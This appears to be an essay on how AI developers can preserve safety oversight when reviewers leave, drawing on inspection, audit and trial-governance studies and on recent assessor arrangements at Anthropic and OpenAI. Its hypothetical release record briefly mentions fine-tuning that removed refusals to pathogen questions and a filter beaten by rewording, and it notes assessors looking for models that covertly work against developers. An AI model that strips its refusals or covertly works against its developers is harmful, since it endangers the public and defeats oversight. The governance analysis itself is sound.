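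An auditor's familiarity with a factory and its managers therefore lowered the number of violations she reported, while her general expertise raised it. Suppose a firm replaces an auditor who knows the factory and has five years' service with one who is new to the factory and has one year's service. On these figures, being new to the factory adds about 4% to the violations reported, but inexperience takes away about 17%, so the new auditor reports about 13% fewer overall. A replacement who also had five years' service would report about 4% more.

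The evidence that expertise improves scrutiny is less consistent than the evidence that familiarity weakens it. At the device plants, an investigator's experience at other plants had almost no effect on recalls in most versions of the analysis. When Ball and colleagues compared each investigator only with herself, each earlier inspection at another plant was associated with a recall hazard about 1% lower. Short and colleagues also cite studies in which government inspectors became less strict as they gained experience.

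A new inspector may be stricter without being more accurate, though. She may report every trivial breach because she can't yet tell which ones matter, and nobody knows how many violations the factories had. Recalls are a better measure because they reflect what went wrong later.

In the factory audits, who paid mattered more than how familiar the auditors were with the factory. Teams reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. A supplier that changed its auditors but kept paying them would have fixed only the smaller problem. AI companies pay their own reviewers, so replacing a reviewer doesn't change who pays.

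### Why newcomers can teach an organisation

Newcomers can also help because they don't yet believe what everyone else does. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) studies this with a computer simulation of an organisation with 50 members. The model represents the world as 30 statements, each either true or false. Each member starts with a randomly chosen belief, or no opinion, about each statement. The organisation also has a "code", a set of official beliefs that starts out blank.

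In each period, members who disagree with the code may adopt its view, with a probability March calls the rate of socialisation. Meanwhile, the code moves towards the majority view of the members who are right about more facts than it is. Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops, even if some of the shared beliefs are wrong. Fast socialisation tends to make the final beliefs less accurate, because members give up their own views before the organisation has learned from them.

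March then let members leave at random and gave their replacements random beliefs. The recruits knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, but moderate turnover still improved the code when socialisation was fast. Long-serving members mostly knew what was already in the code, whereas a recruit was occasionally right about something the code had wrong. When socialisation was slow, turnover made the code less accurate, because people left before they had learned much. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more realistic features to the simulation, also finds that low turnover helps and offsets the harm from fast socialisation.

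Turnover mattered most when the world changed. In March's simulation, each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in every period. At that rate, a belief that was right at the start has only a 75% chance of being right after 17 periods if nobody updates it. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then became no better than guesswork. When each member had a 10% chance of leaving in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate. AI reviewers also work in changing conditions, since a safeguard that worked for one model may fail for the next.

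High turnover did harm in Carley's simulation, probably because her organisation had no store of knowledge like March's code, which survives every departure. An AI company is more like March's organisation if it writes down its reasons, and more like Carley's if its file contains only the vetting condition.

March's model also makes it easy for the organisation to benefit from newcomers, because the code learns only from members who are more accurate than it is. A real company may not know which new reviewers are right until something goes wrong, and may listen to whoever has been there longest.

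March notes that turnover would help much less if the organisation hired people who already shared its views. A replacement reviewer from a rival AI developer may bring few new beliefs, and would not bring the experience of other industries that David Robinson found missing at OpenAI.

### Rotating financial auditors

Financial auditors resemble AI reviewers more closely than factory inspectors do, because they work with the same client year after year and rely heavily on judgement. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must step down after five years and stay away for another five. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) studied this rule using confidential records from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors. The records covered more than 3,300 companies and 3,852 changes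 of lead partner between 2008 and 2014.

On average, audit quality did not decline over a partner's five years, and the study found little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. The study used several measures of quality, including restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Incoming partners worked extra hours in their first year, and at large clients they seem to have shadowed their predecessors before taking over. That effort may have prevented a loss of quality. Five years may also be too short for familiarity to do much harm, particularly when auditors know that the regulator may inspect their work.

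Gipper and colleagues cite earlier studies in which audit quality rose, fell or stayed the same after a compulsory change of partner. Many of these used small samples or came from other countries.

Replacing the whole audit firm had clearer effects, both good and bad. A new firm was more likely to report a serious weakness in the client's financial controls, which suggests that it noticed things its predecessor had missed or tolerated. But the PCAOB was also more likely to find fault with the new firm's audit, probably because the firm's staff didn't yet know the client.

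PCAOB's more recent *Data Points* (2025) reports that about 3% of companies a year announced a serious restatement from 2005 to 2024. Of those, 29% had changed auditor in the previous year, compared with 11% of all companies. These figures imply that about 8% of companies that changed auditor went on to announce a serious restatement, against 2.4% of the rest. Dan Goelzer, quoted in Dunshee's *Changing Auditors?* (2025), argues that a new auditor has no incentive to overlook past mistakes.

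The cause could also run the other way, since a company with troubled accounts may dismiss its auditor, or the auditor may resign. Similarly, Gipper and colleagues found that when an individual partner left early without an obvious reason such as retirement, the client was more likely to have restated its accounts, or the PCAOB to have criticised the audit. Departures at the end of a partner's five-year term provide a fairer test because their timing doesn't depend on how the audit went, and these made little difference to audit quality.

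### Rotation is not resignation

When the FDA sends a different investigator to a plant, the first one goes on inspecting other plants. The agency keeps her expertise, and her successor can still phone her. When a reviewer resigns from an AI company, the company loses her expertise along with her familiarity. These studies therefore provide little evidence that resignations improve oversight, even though both rotation and resignation count as turnover.

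The FDA also had at least 226 investigators to rotate among device plants in each year of the study, all applying the same federal regulations. An AI company may have only two people who can judge whether an answer about pathogens is dangerous, and part of the standard they apply may be unwritten. If one leaves, the company may have to choose between a newcomer without the expertise and a remaining specialist who has worked with the same product team for years.

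People on a rota move whether or not their managers like them. Resignations and dismissals are more selective and may remove the overseers who object most. A company could therefore have high turnover and still end up with reviewers who share its assumptions.

Knowing a site's history may matter more in AI oversight than in device plant inspections. A red team tester who remembers that an earlier fix was superficial knows where to look in the next model. The inspection studies measured what newcomers missed by not knowing a site's history only to the extent that it led to more recalls or fewer reported violations.

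The evidence supports moving trained reviewers between products on a schedule, a few at a time, and keeping them available to their successors. It does not support a particular number of years between moves. The extra recalls appeared at an FDA investigator's second consecutive visit, normally about two years after her first, but audit partners worked with the same client for five years with no measurable decline. March's 10% turnover can't be converted into years because a period in his model has no fixed length.

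Nobody has tested any of this inside an AI company, and none of these studies isolates what happens when an organisation unexpectedly loses one of its few specialists. The hypothetical company could still apply the distinction between a site and a skill by moving the reviewer to another product and giving her old one to a trained colleague who has never worked with that team. If the product team then asked to drop the vetting condition, the colleague could ask her what it was for. She could describe the pathogen test, and he could ask why nobody had repeated it since.

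## What keeps oversight working when people leave

The hypothetical company had several chances to save the vetting condition. The reviewer could have written down her reason for it, or her successor could have sat beside her during one last review. The company could also have required the successor's signature before anyone changed a release condition. Only the signature rule would have given the successor the power to block a change, but she would still have needed to know the reviewer's reason to judge when to use it.

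### A record of one release decision

A useful record has to help a reader who wasn't there and who faces a slightly different question. Two pages might be enough for the fine-tuning decision.

| Entry | What the reviewer might write |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the model. Only customers we have vetted may fine-tune it. |
| Reason | After fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless-looking examples, the model answered 60 questions about pathogens that it had refused before. |
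| Meaning of "vetted" | We have interviewed the customer and checked its security. A completed form is not enough. |
| Options rejected | Open fine-tuning to everyone behind a filter. An early filter failed when a tester reworded the questions. |
| Risks accepted | Customers could train the model to write scam messages. We rely on existing filters to catch these, so look again if the filters change. |
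| Disagreement | One tester wanted a ban on reselling access. The chief executive decided that it could wait. |
| When to reconsider | Someone has repeated the fine-tuning on a newer model, with new questions, and the refusals held. |
| Whom to ask | The tester who ran the fine-tuning, and a named person outside the safety team. |

Rejected options are worth recording because people often propose them again. When the product team argues that the newest model refuses dangerous questions more reliably, the successor can see from the record what evidence to ask for. She can also justifiably drop the condition if the new test comes out well. The contact outside the safety team matters if a reorganisation breaks up that team.

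No published study appears to have tested whether records like this improve AI release decisions. In the American pilot on IRB precedents, summaries written later had to rely on thin files, which suggests that it is better to write the record when the decision is made. Reviewers may leave out their disagreements if they expect lawyers to read the record. A successor may also not know that the record exists. The company could reduce that risk by attaching the record to the condition, so that anyone who asks to change the condition has to open the record first.

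### One meeting together

Some medical trials run so long that their overseers change several times. STAMPEDE, a British prostate cancer trial, compares ten treatments with standard care over about 20 years, and its organisers have updated the standard care five times. Someone who joins its oversight committee late has to judge results that depend on choices made long before they arrived.

According to *Practical guidance for running late-phase platform protocols for clinical trials* (Love, Cafferty and colleagues, 2022), new committee members should ideally receive a summary of past decisions, and new and departing members should aim to attend at least one meeting together. The guidance also recommends succession planning and "history training" for new staff at the units that run the trials. It came from a one-day meeting in 2019 of 26 people from six British trials units. They had a lot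 of practical experience, but they did not compare committees that followed the advice with those that didn't.

The summary can explain why the trial changed its standard care, while the shared meeting lets a newcomer see whose opinion the others wait for and which results make the departing member uneasy. Similarly, during a release review, the departing reviewer could stop at a harmless-looking request and explain to her replacement why she would test it.

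Ordinary notice periods may be too short for a departing reviewer to work through a release with their successor. If a company makes five major releases a year, evenly spaced, they come about 73 days apart. A reviewer who gives four weeks' notice at a random moment has only a 38% chance (28/73) of still being there for the next one. A reviewer the company dismisses gets no handover. A deputy who attends every review solves both problems, because the overlap happens before anyone knows the reviewer is leaving. However, this takes a second skilled person's time, which a small team may not have.

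Overlap can also pass on the old reviewer's blind spots. The evidence from factory inspections suggests that a newcomer is valuable partly because she doesn't know what her predecessor thought was safe to skip. A new reviewer could therefore test the model and write down her concerns before reading the old file or attending the joint meeting.

### When procedures soften the loss

If the knowledge is in the procedure, losing a person should matter less. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) examined this idea using 48 months of turnover data from the American stores of a large retail chain. On average, higher turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service. Turnover did less harm to performance in stores with high process conformance, meaning that managers tried hard to keep work in line with set standards.

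The study compared stores within one chain, which removes many differences between companies. It does not rule out that managers who enforced the standards were also better at training new staff. Ton and Huckman also chose a setting where workers mostly repeat tasks that the organisation already knows how to do. Running last year's jailbreak tests on a new model is work of that kind, unlike deciding whether an unfamiliar behaviour is dangerous.

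*Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) used data from 30 divisions of a single agency and found that, for highly standardised tasks, performance was best at a moderate level of turnover and worse at higher or lower levels. Even good procedures may therefore give an organisation less protection when turnover is high, perhaps because somebody still has to teach them to each new arrival.

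The most useful procedure for the hypothetical company might be to automatically send any request to change a release condition to the current safety reviewer and the contacts named in the record. The old reviewer would then have received the request even after the company had moved her to another product, although this would not have helped her recognise a new kind of attack.

### Powers that come with the job

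A successor's knowledge doesn't help if they hear about a launch too late or the chief executive can ignore them. A company can reduce that risk by attaching powers to the post, so the next holder has them from the first day. The leading developers' published policies include some of these protections.

| Safeguard | Current example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duties attached to a named post | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company leaves the post empty or picks someone compliant |
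| Required sign-off | Anthropic's officer and chief executive decide together on the basis of a Risk Report | The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them |
| Power to delay | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Nobody tells the committee what went wrong |
| Fixed terms | One year for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Everyone's term may end together, or leadership may drop a critic |
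| Public notice of policy changes | Anthropic's change log | The notice may come too late to prevent the change |
| A named deputy | No public commitment known | The deputy leaves with her boss |
| Public notice of a vacancy | No public commitment known | The company calls someone "acting" head for a year |

Google DeepMind leaves release decisions to groups, which can withstand one person's departure more easily than a single post can. But outsiders have a harder time telling who is responsible for a group's decision, or whether the person who used to ask the hard questions still attends.

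A sign-off rule needs a default for when the post is vacant. If releases can go ahead without the signature, the company can remove the check by leaving the post vacant. If releases must stop, managers under pressure have a strong reason to appoint the first candidate who will sign. A deputy the board has approved in advance avoids both problems for a few months, but only if she has followed the work closely enough to know when to refuse.

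A reviewer who has a veto may also be unwilling to use it. If she blocks a launch in her first month, she strains relations with colleagues whose trust she hasn't yet earned, and she may doubt her own judgement. The company could require anyone who overrules her to give a written reason, with a copy to the board. That would make it less risky for her to object and harder for the chief executive to ignore her.

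Staggered terms spread departures out. *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?* argues that the damage from turnover depends on how good the departing staff were, which posts they held and how spread out their departures were, as well as on the skills of those who stay and those who arrive. This is a theory about why earlier studies disagreed, but it fits what happened to Britain's data ethics board, where every seat fell vacant at once. If all the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group began their one-year terms in January, leadership could replace the whole group in a day. If half began in July instead, the other half would have six months' experience at each changeover. With two-year terms staggered by a year, they would have a year's experience.

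Announcing a vacancy would take a company very little effort. A public list of safety posts, with each holder's name and starting date, would have settled much of the argument over whether OpenAI's Preparedness team still existed, though it would not have shown whether the holders had any influence.

### Assessors who work inside the company

An outside assessor who returns for each new model may remember a developer's promise after everyone who made it has left. Two companies began giving such assessors desks in the autumn of 2026.

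On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team employee-like access. It also said evaluators should not hold shares in a developer they assess. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

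METR had worked under stricter terms before. In October it reviewed one section of Anthropic's August Risk Report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication and redact any part of the review, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only the internal Risk Report, so they had few secrets to reveal.

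The next report drew on much deeper access, and Anthropic removed far more of the report's content. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October announcement described, though the two descriptions may cover different pieces of work. Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

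Much of what METR learned therefore exists only in the memories of its six researchers and in files that outsiders cannot read. The public can see the conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. If another evaluator takes over in two years, it may face the same problem as the successor who found a condition in the file but no test.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and each has a narrower job. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run and, separately, its monitoring. Transluce will review tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

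OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information or delay publication. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the Safety and Security Committee will receive its full, unredacted report. That report could give the committee information that doesn't depend on the head of safety. Transluce will also publish a list of its access requests and OpenAI's decisions. If the list shows that OpenAI refused some records in 2026, the next team will know to ask for them again.

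The limits on conversation between assessors and employees may matter more for institutional memory. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

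In the hypothetical case, the former reviewer now works on a different product. Only she could tell an assessor why the condition exists, but she probably wouldn't be on an approved list because her current job has nothing to do with safety. She might also hesitate to contact the assessor if her employer had to know first. Including former holders of each safety post on the list would be an easy way to address this.

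### When the assessors leave, or change sides

Assessors change jobs too. If each member of Apollo's six-person team had a 20% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leaving during the four-month stay would be 36%. The rest of the team could probably carry on. Departures between visits are a bigger risk. Transluce's staff will use devices that OpenAI provides on site, so some of their working notes may have to stay there when the six weeks end. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and sending back some of the same people would preserve knowledge that can't be kept in notes.

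An assessor may also join the company she is assessing. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a standard that a group of AI evaluators published for independent evaluations. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer, but none about recent jobs or pending offers. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the answer to the question about current employment was "No", although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

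METR disclosed this itself, and Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures. There is also no sign that the job talks softened the result. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, though rapid progress is also good news for a company preparing to sell shares. Still, a reader can't tell what the evaluator would have written without the prospect of a job.

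Other fields look further back when checking for conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman notes that the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, the EU's criteria for experts who help investigate AI developers cover the previous 12 months, while the European Medicines Agency bars people who have worked for the drug industry within three years. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors.

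A long cooling-off period can keep people with useful knowledge out of assessments. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. A three-year bar would have kept him off that project, and the team would have lost whatever he knew about how the company works. One compromise would let former employees advise the assessment team but not write its conclusions. For assessors moving to AI companies, a ban on discussing jobs during an assessment and for six months afterwards would remove the most obvious temptation without ending anyone's career.

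A company could also hire all of an assessor's staff at once by buying the firm. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so a rival of OpenAI may own part of the firm. Employing several assessors, as OpenAI does, limits the damage if one is sold.

### What the law requires

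California's SB 53 legally requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, review it every year and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework has to describe the company's internal governance, but the law does not require a specific safety role, a minimum number of staff or a handover when someone leaves.

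The duty to follow the framework gives a company's promises some legal force. If Anthropic's framework assigns certain duties to a Responsible Scaling Officer, ignoring them could bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But a company that fears penalties can promise less, and it can remove such a position as long as it publishes a reason, so later readers might at least learn why the position disappeared.

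The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulating continuity. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign it must clearly assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and assuring risk, and must give these roles adequate resources. They must also keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years. With annual turnover of 20%, only about 11% of the people who made a decision would still be at the company by the end of those ten years.

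Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is law, and a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. The weak point for institutional memory is what the records contain. A company could keep the hypothetical file for ten years, and a successor who read its one-line condition still wouldn't learn about the pathogen test.

The White House accord of September 2026 deals with staffing most directly but has the least legal force. Its commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic says they include a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

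Most of these companies already have people working on safety, so the deadline may change little at first. A company could also form a team in December and disband it in March without breaking any law. The January standards could make that harder by asking each company to report who holds its main safety posts, who fills in when a post is vacant, and what a new holder receives on the first day.
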